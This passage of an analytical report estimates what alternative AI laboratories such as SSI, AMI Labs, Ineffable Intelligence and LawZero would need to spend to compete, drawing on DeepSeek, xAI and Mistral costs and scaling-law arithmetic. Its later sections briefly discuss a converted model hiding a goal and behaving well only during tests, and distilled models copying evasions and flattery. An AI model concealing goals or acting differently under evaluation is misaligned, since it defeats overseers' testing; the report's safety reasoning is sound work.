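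There is little evidence for such a model. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said in early August 2026 that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another SSI investor, called an unnamed new model the most important release of the year. SSI does not appear to have released a model by the end of August. When the rumours began, it had gone two years without publishing any research.

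By the companies' own account, Nvidia invested only after getting "rare access" to the secret research. That makes its investment a better sign than one based only on Sutskever's reputation. But Nvidia also sells the chips, so it can do reasonably well out of the deal even if the research fails.

### Is SSI a safety-motivated architecture program?

SSI states a safety aim more plainly than AMI or Ineffable does. But the definition also requires a distinct design chosen mainly because it should be safer, and outsiders can't tell what SSI's design is or why Sutskever chose it.

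His public complaint that current models generalise badly is mostly about capability. Better generalisation could also help with safety, if a model that behaves honestly in familiar situations then stays honest in unfamiliar ones. Continual learning could hurt safety, because a model's parameters could change after an evaluator tests it, and the results might no longer describe the model people are using.

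A respectable reason for secrecy, which Conjecture also gave, is that a powerful method might help less careful developers. But SSI has published nothing comparable to Conjecture's design principles, which at least let readers argue about whether systems built that way would be safer.

I would be tempting fate to classify a company by its name, and the classification has large consequences.

Adding SSI's $7 billion to the safety programs' maximum of about $350 million would make the total 21 times as large, and SSI would account for 95 per cent of it. Safer designs would then look well funded because of a method that outsiders cannot inspect. The totals here therefore exclude SSI. They would include it if it published enough to show what it has changed and why the change should make AI safer.

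### AMI Labs

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. He now chairs AMI Labs, based in Paris. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. AMI had about a dozen employees at the time, and IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) reported that it planned to have 50 researchers within six months. The launch reports list Nvidia among the investors but do not name a computing supplier.

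LeCun considers language models a dead end, a view he repeated in July 2026 in a talk covered by Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. AMI is building world models, which predict how a physical situation will change. A self-driving car needs to predict where a bouncing ball will go, but not the texture of the ball. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), therefore makes its predictions about a compressed summary of the scene. In simplified form, training reduces

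error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the scene now, y is the scene a moment later and a is an action taken in between. The encoder E turns a scene into a short list of numbers, and the predictor P estimates the next list. A video frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in three colours contains three million numbers, of which the encoder might keep the equivalent of a thousand. One danger is that an encoder that gives every scene the same list would bring the error to zero and learn nothing, so the training method also has to keep the lists informative.

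Such a system can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the predictor and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. AMI hopes to sell this where reliability, controllability and safety matter, such as in factories and hospitals. That is a safety benefit for customers, but Bengio designed Scientist AI to avoid choosing actions to reach goals. AMI's funding is therefore better evidence of how much an alternative design can raise than of support for safer AI in Bengio's sense.

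Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. This is respectable progress for a young research programme, but it falls well short of rivalling frontier models. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, had warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product within three months or revenue within six months.

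### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver helped build AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was about five months old when it announced $1.1 billion in funding at a $5.1 billion valuation (Tech.eu, *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round*, April 2026). The only available staff figure, 10 to 50, comes from a company directory (Distill Intelligence, *Latest Ineffable Intelligence News & Updates*). By September Silver had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, four of them former DeepMind colleagues. Google is both an investor and the preferred cloud supplier, and *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there.

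Frontier developers already use reinforcement learning, but only after pretraining a model on human text. Silver wants to skip the human text. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, summarize the method as "No pre-training." Ineffable Intelligence's agents would learn by trial and error in simulated environments. In an interview quoted in City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel, a useful shortcut that will run out.

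Giving up that shortcut is expensive. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, each from 10 options, and the agent gets a reward only at the end. An agent choosing at random succeeds with probability

(1/10)²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

so it will never find anything to reinforce. If pretraining has taught a model to make each choice correctly 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about once in 87 attempts. An agent without pretraining needs easier tasks to start on, or rewards for partial progress.

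AlphaZero learned by playing against copies of itself, so its first opponents were as weak as it was, and the rules of the game determined who won. Few problems in science or business offer both an easy start and a clear measure of success. AlphaStar, the StarCraft system that Silver built with three of his new cofounders, began by imitating human games. However, AlphaZero showed that a system can become stronger than any human player without human examples, and Ineffable's investors are paying to explore that possibility.

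Bengio worries that AI systems can acquire unintended goals both from imitating people and from being rewarded for outcomes. Ineffable's agent never imitates people, so it can't pick up deception from their writing, but its training consists entirely of rewards for outcomes. In June 2026 Stanciuc described Ineffable as having grand ambitions and no product, so its investors had little to judge besides the method's promise and Silver's past work.

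### The sums side by side

Adaption Labs, another neolab on Kahn's list, raised $50 million in February 2026. Noeri, a company started by two Stanford professors to build AI that keeps improving through use, launched with $110 million. The table compares each sum, assumed to be spread over three years, with Anthropic's research and development spending of $19.5 billion a year.

| Organisation | Raised or promised | Latest known valuation | Staff | Yearly budget over three years | Anthropic's spending as a multiple |
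|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | About $7 billion | $32 billion, April 2025 | Over 50 | $2.3 billion | 8 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 10–50 | $370 million | 53 |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | $4.5 billion | About 12 at launch | $340 million | 57 |
| LawZero, public commitment | Up to $225 million | None, as a non-profit | 15 at launch | $75 million | 260 |
| Noeri | $110 million | Not given | Not given | $37 million | 530 |
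| Adaption Labs | $50 million | Not given | Not given | $17 million | 1,200 |

Of these laboratories, only SSI has a budget within a factor of ten of Anthropic's. If LawZero receives the full commitment, it will have more than four times what Adaption Labs raised. Its budget would then no longer be unusually small for a laboratory with an unproven method, though it would still be small compared with the budgets of laboratories with the most famous founders.

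### What attracts the money

Investors are open about how much the founder matters. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* calls Ineffable "the ultimate people bet". Two Sequoia partners flew to London to meet Silver, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. JNS names Sutskever as the main reason investors were backing SSI.

A famous founder alone does not guarantee funding on AMI's scale. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and LawZero and AMI each started with around a dozen researchers and a plan to replace the standard design, but AMI launched with 34 times as much money. The promise of profit is the most obvious explanation for a gap that large, though the two men differ in other ways. Bengio chose a non-profit partly to avoid market pressure, so he may never have sought an investment like LeCun's. Conjecture could offer investors a profit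 but had less famous founders, and it raised roughly $10 million in 2022, when investor demand was also much weaker.

Investors don't need to think that a method will probably work. Leaving aside later share issues and the time they must wait, a fair price for a company is

price = chance of success × value if it succeeds

An investor who buys into Ineffable at a valuation of $5.1 billion and gives it a 5 per cent chance of success breaks even on average if success would make it worth $102 billion. Anthropic raised $79.4 billion in a single share sale, so investors can easily imagine such a value. They can therefore value a laboratory in the billions while believing that its method will probably fail. Conjecture was harder to sell because a promise to keep AI within a roughly human range lowers the value of success.

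Investors can also profit from the sale of a company before anyone knows whether its method works, an option LawZero can't offer its backers. World Labs, a world-model company founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, was worth about $5 billion in early 2026. In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in AMD shares, as InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026) reports. If regulators approve, investors who bought at the earlier price will gain about 64 per cent in under a year. AMD wanted the researchers and their expertise in simulating three-dimensional scenes, which are valuable whether or not world models overtake language models. That same month another world-model company, Emulate, was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina's *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in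 talks to raise $700M* (2026).

The billions invested in these laboratories are good evidence that investors will fund a different method, but not that the method can compete. SSI could settle the question for its own method by publishing a comparison with a standard model trained with the same amount of computing, but a private company has little reason to do so early. Secrecy keeps richer rivals from copying a good idea and prevents a bad result from lowering the company's valuation in its next funding round. AMI promised to release its code openly, yet by September 2026 a TechCrunch article about secretive world-model companies used it as the main example, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

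Publicly funded programs have less of this freedom. ARIA had to explain publicly why it cancelled its largest award, and anyone can examine LawZero's theorem for weak points. This makes it harder for them to keep funders through a run of bad results. But a claim that a system is safe needs outside checking more than a claim that it is capable, because many of the people at risk never invested.

Investors' patience also has limits. Globes reports that some of SSI's backers are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, although he told them from the start not to expect one before superintelligence. Conjecture, which had about $10 million in backing, was selling transcription software. SSI's $7 billion gives it more time than Conjecture had, but its investors may be no more patient.

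## What it cost later entrants to approach the frontier

DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral all started in 2023, when OpenAI was already well ahead, and used the standard method, so they had no new design to invent or test. A program that has to develop a new design will probably pay at least as much for the same capability, which makes these companies' spending a rough minimum. That figure is probably too low because it leaves out companies that spent money and failed.

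### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost $5.576 million, assuming a rate of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Headlines soon treated $6 million as the cost of the whole model.

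The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per fragment:

operations ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

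To do that in 2.788 million hours, the chips had to run at about a third of the H100's peak speed, which is ordinary for pretraining. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million hours from its own scaling formulas.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates its performance as comparable to V3's or worse. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, V3's mixture-of-experts design explains nearly all of the difference in GPU hours.

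But the final run was a small part of the cost. The figure in DeepSeek's technical report excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93 per cent, took a team several months to develop, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Their report, *DeepSeek Debates*, estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. Together that is more than 450 times the cost of the final run, though High-Flyer also used the chips for trading.

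Leaked accounts suggest a much smaller sum. DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, about ten times its total for 2025, according to The Information's *Deepseek*. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* relays the same reporting and gives net losses of 935 million yuan for 2025 and about 715 million for those seven months. Adding revenue to losses implies costs of roughly $136 million for 2025 and about $177 million for the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about $300 million a year.

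These accounts are hard to reconcile with the hardware estimate. Spread over five years, $2.5 billion is about $510 million a year, nearly four times the total cost that the accounts imply for 2025. Either Patel and colleagues' estimate is too high or much of the hardware is on High-Flyer's books. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* reports that High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only funder until 2026, so the second explanation is quite possible. If none of the hardware cost appears in DeepSeek's accounts, the true total for 2025 was about $650 million.

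A fair range for 2025 is therefore $140 million to $650 million, or 25 to 115 times the widely quoted figure. The low end is nearly twice the $75 million a year that LawZero would have if it spread its public commitment over three years.

### DeepSeek in 2026

That spending did not keep DeepSeek level with the leaders. The company said in April 2026 that its V4 model had redefined the state of the art for open models. Outside evaluations suggested that V4 trailed the best models from some American and Chinese competitors, according to *DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was less optimistic than the April announcement, describing a reliance on Nvidia chips and a persistent Chinese lag behind the United States, according to Chinese media reports relayed by Fortune (2026).

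Liang once said that bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been, but in 2026 the company took outside money for the first time. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cites a filing by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly, which put the round at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and the valuation above $52 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself. Sacra, which compiles data on private companies, cites an unconfirmed report of another $15.9 billion in October.

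One reason for the change is that the industry has shifted its attention from chatbots to agents, which need much more computing. Over three years, $7.4 billion would be about $2.5 billion a year, eight times DeepSeek's rate of spending in early 2026. The 2025 range is therefore what it cost DeepSeek to be a strong follower for one year, and remaining one will probably cost billions.

### xAI: buying the machines first

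Elon Musk's xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023 and tried to catch up by building very large data centres. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so xAI's finances appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Capital expenditure on AI rose from $463 million in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025, a total of $18.8 billion.

xAI's spending let it build quickly. It brought the first cluster of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days by reusing an existing factory building, whereas a new 100-megawatt data centre normally takes about two years. By March 2026, Colossus and its successor together had chips rated at about a gigawatt.

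Research and development in SpaceX's AI business cost $1.2 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025. Adding these sums to capital expenditure would probably count some chips twice, because companies spread the cost of hardware over later years' expenses. The AI business also includes X, the social network, whose development has little to do with Grok. X presumably accounts for most of the business's $4.0 billion operating loss in 2023, when AI investment had barely begun.

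Taken at face value, xAI's $5.1 billion for 2025 is 8 to 37 times DeepSeek's estimated cost for the year. Even if a good part of it went to X, xAI spent far more on research than DeepSeek did.

According to SpaceX, Grok reached frontier-level performance within two years of Grok-1, as measured by GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. SpaceX chose this single test for a document meant to sell shares. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that rivals had overshadowed Grok by October 2026.

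SpaceX's later spending does not measure what Grok cost. Its AI capital expenditure reached $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $16.4 billion in the third, but most of the AI unit's $7.6 billion in third-quarter revenue came from renting computing capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) also credits the purchase of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, with contributing to revenue. Cory Johnson, a market strategist quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), thinks the capacity was available to rent because Grok had failed to impress.

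xAI therefore shows that a newcomer can buy a place near the frontier in about two years, but also that a huge cluster doesn't guarantee a leading model. Owning the cluster did limit the damage, because SpaceX could rent it to the competition. A non-profit that rents its chips would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

### Mistral: billions for a European alternative

Mistral, a Paris company, raised €105 million in its first round in June 2023, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026). LawZero's maximum public commitment is almost twice that. Mistral later raised €1.7 billion in 2025 and €3 billion in September 2026 (Mealha, 2026, *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*). These three rounds total €4.8 billion, about $5.8 billion, excluding the rounds in between.

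Mistral's total funding is a poor measure of what its models cost, because much of the new money is for data centres and the company plans to rent some of their capacity to others. It was already spending €4 billion on data centres, and it expects annual recurring revenue to pass a billion by the end of 2026.

The money hasn't made Mistral an obvious leader even among developers of open models. Patel and colleagues ranked DeepSeek ahead of it in January 2025. Investors still seem to agree, since Mistral's September 2026 valuation of a little over €21 billion ($25 billion) was about half of DeepSeek's. Investors also care about sales and politics, so this is weak evidence about the quality of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the extra computing would let the company train "bigger and faster models". Mistral is better evidence of the cost of remaining an independent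 developer than of the cost of reaching the frontier.

Germany's Aleph Alpha no longer tries to compete at the frontier and instead concentrates on governments and regulated industries, according to Mealha.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

Later entrants know in advance that a method works. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, by January 2025. Patel and colleagues attribute this speed partly to the method being new, so that a little computing still brought large gains. They expected the delay between leaders and followers to grow as the leaders learned to scale the method.

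Later entrants get some of the knowledge for free. DeepSeek published the main techniques behind V3, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy them almost immediately. A follower can skip many of the experiments that failed before a technique worked, but it still has to get the technique running on its own machines.

Open-weight models save far more when the goal is to adapt an existing model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the computing used to train two models with 70 billion parameters each. Apertus, a Swiss model, took around 6 million chip-hours to train from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens. A version of Llama adapted for South-East Asian languages was trained on another 200 billion tokens, which took about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly one-eightieth as many. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $12 million for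 Apertus and $150,000 for the Llama adaptation.

Another shortcut is distillation, which means training on the outputs of a better model. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples, using outputs from a reasoning model, and they learned to reason too. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had itself trained partly on outputs from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms prohibit. A follower that uses distillation gets worked answers without paying to discover how to produce them, so its budget understates what the capability cost to create.

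The last saving comes from waiting, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. In early 2025, Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed fell by a factor of 4 a year, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the factor was as high as 10. A reasonable current range is 3 to 6, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

V3 offers a rough check. It outperformed GPT-4o, which was seven months older, with about a third of the 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI gives as its low estimate for GPT-4o. A threefold fall in the compute needed over seven months is equivalent to a factor of about 6.7 a year. The fall was faster if GPT-4o used more than the low estimate, but if V3 learned from OpenAI's outputs, some of the apparent efficiency came from OpenAI's work. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend, and developers tend to publish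 the tests on which they do well. DeepSeek's paper on R1, for example, left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead.

### What a year's delay saves

Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on a final training run today, and computing prices stay the same. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a follower can match the model after t years for

cost = $1 billion ÷ gᵗ

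| Delay | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | $690 million | $630 million | $550 million |
| One year | $330 million | $250 million | $170 million |
| Two years | $110 million | $63 million | $28 million |

Efficiency gains cut the cost of matching a frontier model by two-thirds to five-sixths after a year, but by less than half after four months, which is about how long the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones. Companies that follow this closely must therefore be spending heavily, borrowing methods and outputs, or scoring well on benchmarks that overstate their models' abilities.

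The table also assumes that the follower is content to match an old model. To stay one year behind, it has to match a newer and more expensive model every year. If the leader's final runs become k times as expensive each year, the follower pays this share of the leader's current cost:

share = 1 ÷ (k × g)

With k at 3, the share is between a ninth and an eighteenth. While the leader spends $1 billion, the follower spends $56 million to $111 million to match the previous year's model. A year later, the leader spends $3 billion and the follower's cost has also tripled, to between $170 million and $330 million. DeepSeek's turn to outside investors in 2026 fits this pattern, although the shift to agents and the shortage of chips probably mattered too.

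These figures cover only the final training run. Salaries do not fall by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, and good researchers may become more expensive as efficiency makes their work more valuable.

### Which savings a new design can keep

A program with a different design can use much of the published engineering. Scientist AI's Predictor would share an ordinary language model's architecture, so it should also benefit from a mixture of experts, more efficient attention, lower-precision arithmetic and software that coordinates thousands of chips. These savings could be large. V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, so even if LawZero's method needed ten times as much computing, a run on that scale would cost about $56 million. If LawZero spent half of its C$300 million on computing, that run would take about half of the computing budget.

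Other improvements may not transfer. Developers have spent years tuning data mixtures and training schedules for models that predict the next fragment of text. A Predictor learns from relabelled statements and has to explain them, so the best settings may be different. LawZero also cannot use methods that reward a model according to the results of its actions, because its design forbids such rewards. This is a serious loss, since agents now account for much of the progress at the frontier.

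*Rethinking LLM Advancement* distinguishes advances that depend on large amounts of computing from those that don't. A small program can test whether the second kind helps its design, but it may have to assume that the first kind does until it can afford a large run. A design that needs three times the standard amount of computing starts a year behind if g is 3. General progress won't close that gap if it improves the standard method just as quickly.

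A harder problem with using another developer's weights is that a base model's knowledge and behavioral tendencies aren't stored in separate parameters, so anyone who downloads the model gets both. If Bengio is right that pretraining on human text can give a model unintended goals, a model that LawZero converts from open weights may already have them. The South-East Asian version of Llama needed only about one-eightieth of the compute of a full training run. A conversion using that little compute would leave most of the original training in place.

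A small amount of further training can still change a model a great deal, as it did for the models that learned to reason from 800,000 samples. Testers can see whether a model has started to reason, because its answers get longer and better, but they can't easily see whether it has lost a goal that it had reason to hide. A converted model that behaves well might be safe, or it might have learned to behave well during tests. Borrowed weights are therefore a weak basis for a safety guarantee, though they may be useful in early experiments.

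A model distilled by imitating an older one might copy its evasions and flattery along with its reasoning. Scientist AI could use the older model's text more safely by recording that the model made a statement without treating the statement as true. LawZero might also use a commercial model to relabel its data, which would save a lot of human work. But if that model consistently mislabeled certain claims as facts, the Predictor would learn them as facts. LawZero could compare labels from several unrelated models and have people check the disagreements, but models trained on the same internet text may make the same mistakes.

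Borrowing model weights is less of a problem for the other programs. Safeguarded AI had a proof checker to catch a bad model's mistakes, and Conjecture could give a small open-weight model a task so narrow that a model with a hidden goal could do little damage. AMI Labs can borrow less, because a language model's weights are of limited use for predicting how physical scenes change.

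## What budget a credible competitor would need

The least expensive way for a laboratory to be credible is to show with small models that its method improves with more computing. Staying level with OpenAI and Anthropic year after year takes vastly more money. Two other goals fall between these in cost: building a working guardrail on someone else's model, and separately pretraining a model about a year behind the frontier. The table gives rough yearly estimates for all four goals. Its last column shows how far LawZero's public commitment would go toward each if LawZero receives it in full and spreads it over three years.

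| What the program would have | Estimated yearly budget | Portion that $75 million a year covers |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale evidence that the method improves with computing | $15–75 million | All |
| A guardrail model on an open-weight base | $35–200 million | 38% to all |
| A separately pretrained model, a year behind the frontier | $1–4 billion | 2–8% |
| Lasting parity with the leaders | $20–40 billion, and rising | 0.2–0.4% |

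### A simple yearly model

The two larger estimates come from a formula that is this report's own simplification, not an established method:

budget = frontier research spending × share of that effort needed ÷ efficiency multiplier

The benchmark for frontier research spending here is Anthropic's, which ran at an annual rate of $19.5 billion in the first half of 2026. A program with a method as efficient as the standard one would need some share of that amount, and a less efficient method would need proportionally more. If the share is 10 per cent and the method is half as efficient (a multiplier of 0.5), the program needs $3.9 billion a year. If the share is 1 per cent and the method is equally efficient (a multiplier of 1), it needs $195 million a year.

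| Share of Anthropic's effort | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $20 million | $39 million | $195 million |
| 1% | $98 million | $195 million | $390 million | $1.95 billion |
| 10% | $975 million | $1.95 billion | $3.9 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 100% | $9.75 billion | $19.5 billion | $39 billion | $195 billion |

The share is the weakest input because it is a judgement about how much a follower can copy, whereas a program can begin to measure its multiplier on small models. The formula also exaggerates the cost of an inefficient method because it scales salaries as well as computing. Computing made up at least 61 per cent of Anthropic's research spending. Doubling only that 61 per cent lowers the estimate from $3.9 billion to about $3.1 billion.

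A fixed grant shrinks relative to frontier budgets as those budgets grow. The next table shows how large an effort $75 million a year would fund relative to Anthropic's, at a multiplier of 1, if Anthropic's research spending grew at different rates.

| Yearly growth in frontier spending | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| Doubling | 0.38% | 0.19% | 0.10% |
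| Tripling | 0.38% | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| Fivefold | 0.38% | 0.08% | 0.02% |

Anthropic's research spending rose about fivefold in the past year, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026 at roughly triple that of 2025. Such growth is unlikely to last. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise by roughly a third, from $770 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027. AI developers can outgrow these suppliers by taking a larger share of new capacity, but only for a while.

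### What small models can predict

Developers can't afford to test every idea in a full-sized model, so they train a series of small ones and extrapolate. They usually measure loss, which is a number for how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. The most widely used formula is

loss = E + A ÷ pᵃ + B ÷ dᵇ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to their small runs. If a is 0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters has about half as much of the loss that comes from being too small.

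Researchers compare two methods by fitting a curve of loss against compute for each. If the new method needs twice as much compute to reach the same loss at every size, its compute multiplier is 0.5. If the gap narrows as the models grow, the method is more promising than any single result from a small model suggests.

Small training runs are very cheap. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model with eight times as much of both needs 64 times the compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

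They tested the approach on a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle: where to put the normalization layers that keep a network's internal numbers in a stable range. About 1,500 small runs, which together cost as much as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model, pointed to the placement that developers now use.

A competitor would need many training runs, because small models are sensitive to their settings, such as how far the algorithm adjusts the parameters at each step. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings at each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not fit a reliable trend. With 64 the trend was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it gave good predictions for a model eight times larger than any used in the fit. A test with too few runs could therefore reject a good new design because nobody had found its best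 settings.

Computing is still affordable at slightly larger model sizes. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports on 72 models, half with 340 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training them all takes about 3 × 10²² operations. This would cost about $66,000 on the chips and terms assumed earlier for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

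The table's low estimate of $15 million a year consists of $10 million for staff (20 people at $500,000 each) and $5 million for computing. The high estimate is for 60 people and 20 training runs of 10²⁴ operations each, with each run about a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's final run. LawZero's launch budget of $20 million a year was enough to cover the low estimate.

### When a small-scale result misleads

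Forecasts become less reliable as they extend to larger models. In a very large model, little avoidable loss remains, so the forecast depends mostly on E, the unavoidable loss, which is hard to estimate from small models. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to independent batches of 128 runs, their estimates of E varied widely. In their comparison of layer placements, fitting a separate E for each curve even made the worse design appear better at very large sizes. DeepSeek-V3 has about 2,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in their tests.

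Loss can also hide weaknesses that users would notice. One example comes from attention, which a language model uses to relate each fragment of text to earlier ones. Full attention compares every fragment with all those before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but can lose details. A hybrid uses full attention in some layers and linear attention in others.

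MiniMax built a hybrid and later gave it up. Sun, who led pretraining for the company's M2 model, explains why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Small hybrids matched full attention on the usual tests, but at a larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team found a cheaper test that tracked this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but Sun didn't know whether that test would still be informative at an even larger scale. He also warns that repeating an experiment a month later, on newer training data, might give the opposite result.

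Another MiniMax experiment used layers that look back only a limited distance. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, this version and full attention both scored 99 on two tests with 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the limited version scored 72 on one test and full attention scored 90, a gap that did not appear in the shorter tests.

Small-scale tests can also underestimate a design. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), several hybrids had almost the same loss as full attention but differed widely in how well they used long texts. Those differences shrank with more training, so a team with little compute might have rejected designs that would have caught up.

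A more basic problem for Scientist AI is that loss would not be a reliable way to compare it with an ordinary model. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, but this holds only if the models learn from the same data, and LawZero wants to change both the data and the training target. It would have to compare its Predictor with an ordinary model on actual tasks, where trends are much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of the cases it examined.

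Experiments on small models can't establish whether the method is safer, either. A model with a few million parameters probably can't conceal a goal, so failing to find a hidden one is only weak evidence that the method is safe. LawZero could look for simpler warning signs, such as whether the Predictor's probabilities shift when a question reveals what the user hopes to hear. Its experiments will probably show whether the method is affordable well before they show whether it is safe.

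### The price of a guardrail

A guardrail is easier to evaluate than a scaling curve because testers can try it on real agents. Suppose a program builds one by converting Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba that has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Training it on another trillion tokens would take about 10²³ operations and cost roughly $230,000. If the new method needed ten times as much computing, the conversion would cost roughly $2.3 million.

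Final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied. On that basis, one conversion would need $9 million to $23 million of computing in total. With 50 people and the lower computing estimate, the budget is about $35 million a year. A program that converted six new base models a year and employed 100 people could need nearly $200 million a year, close to what the formula gives for a 1 per cent share with no penalty.

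Even a new conversion of an open model would start behind the leading agents, because the best open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI describes the gap as about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These sums exclude the cost of running the guardrail. If the guardrail used a tenth as much computing as the agents it checked, guarding all of Anthropic's paid traffic would have cost nearly $500 million a year at the first-half rate. The company deploying the guardrail would presumably pay this. A larger budget wouldn't remove the doubts about borrowed weights.

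### A year behind, or level

By the earlier arithmetic, the final training run for a model one year behind the frontier would cost between a ninth and an eighteenth of what the leader's costs now. If the same share, rounded to between 5 and 10 per cent, applies to all research spending, a competitor would need $1 billion to $2 billion a year, or up to $3.9 billion if its method is half as efficient.

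As a check, DeepSeek's estimated costs for 2025 were 4 to 17 per cent of Anthropic's annualized research spending in the first half of that year. The money DeepSeek raised in 2026, spread over three years, is about 13 per cent of Anthropic's 2026 rate. DeepSeek's figures include the cost of serving users, so its share for research alone was smaller, but a program with a new design would have to pay for more failed attempts.

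A 10 per cent share would probably only let a competitor follow the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that knowledge spreading from the leaders can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a laboratory that understood a new technique on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing.

Parity requires matching the leaders' full effort, which would cost $19.5 billion a year at a multiplier of 1 and $39 billion at 0.5. A grant is unlikely to sustain that spending, so the program would need a large business like Anthropic's, and it would have to win customers before it had caught up with the leaders.

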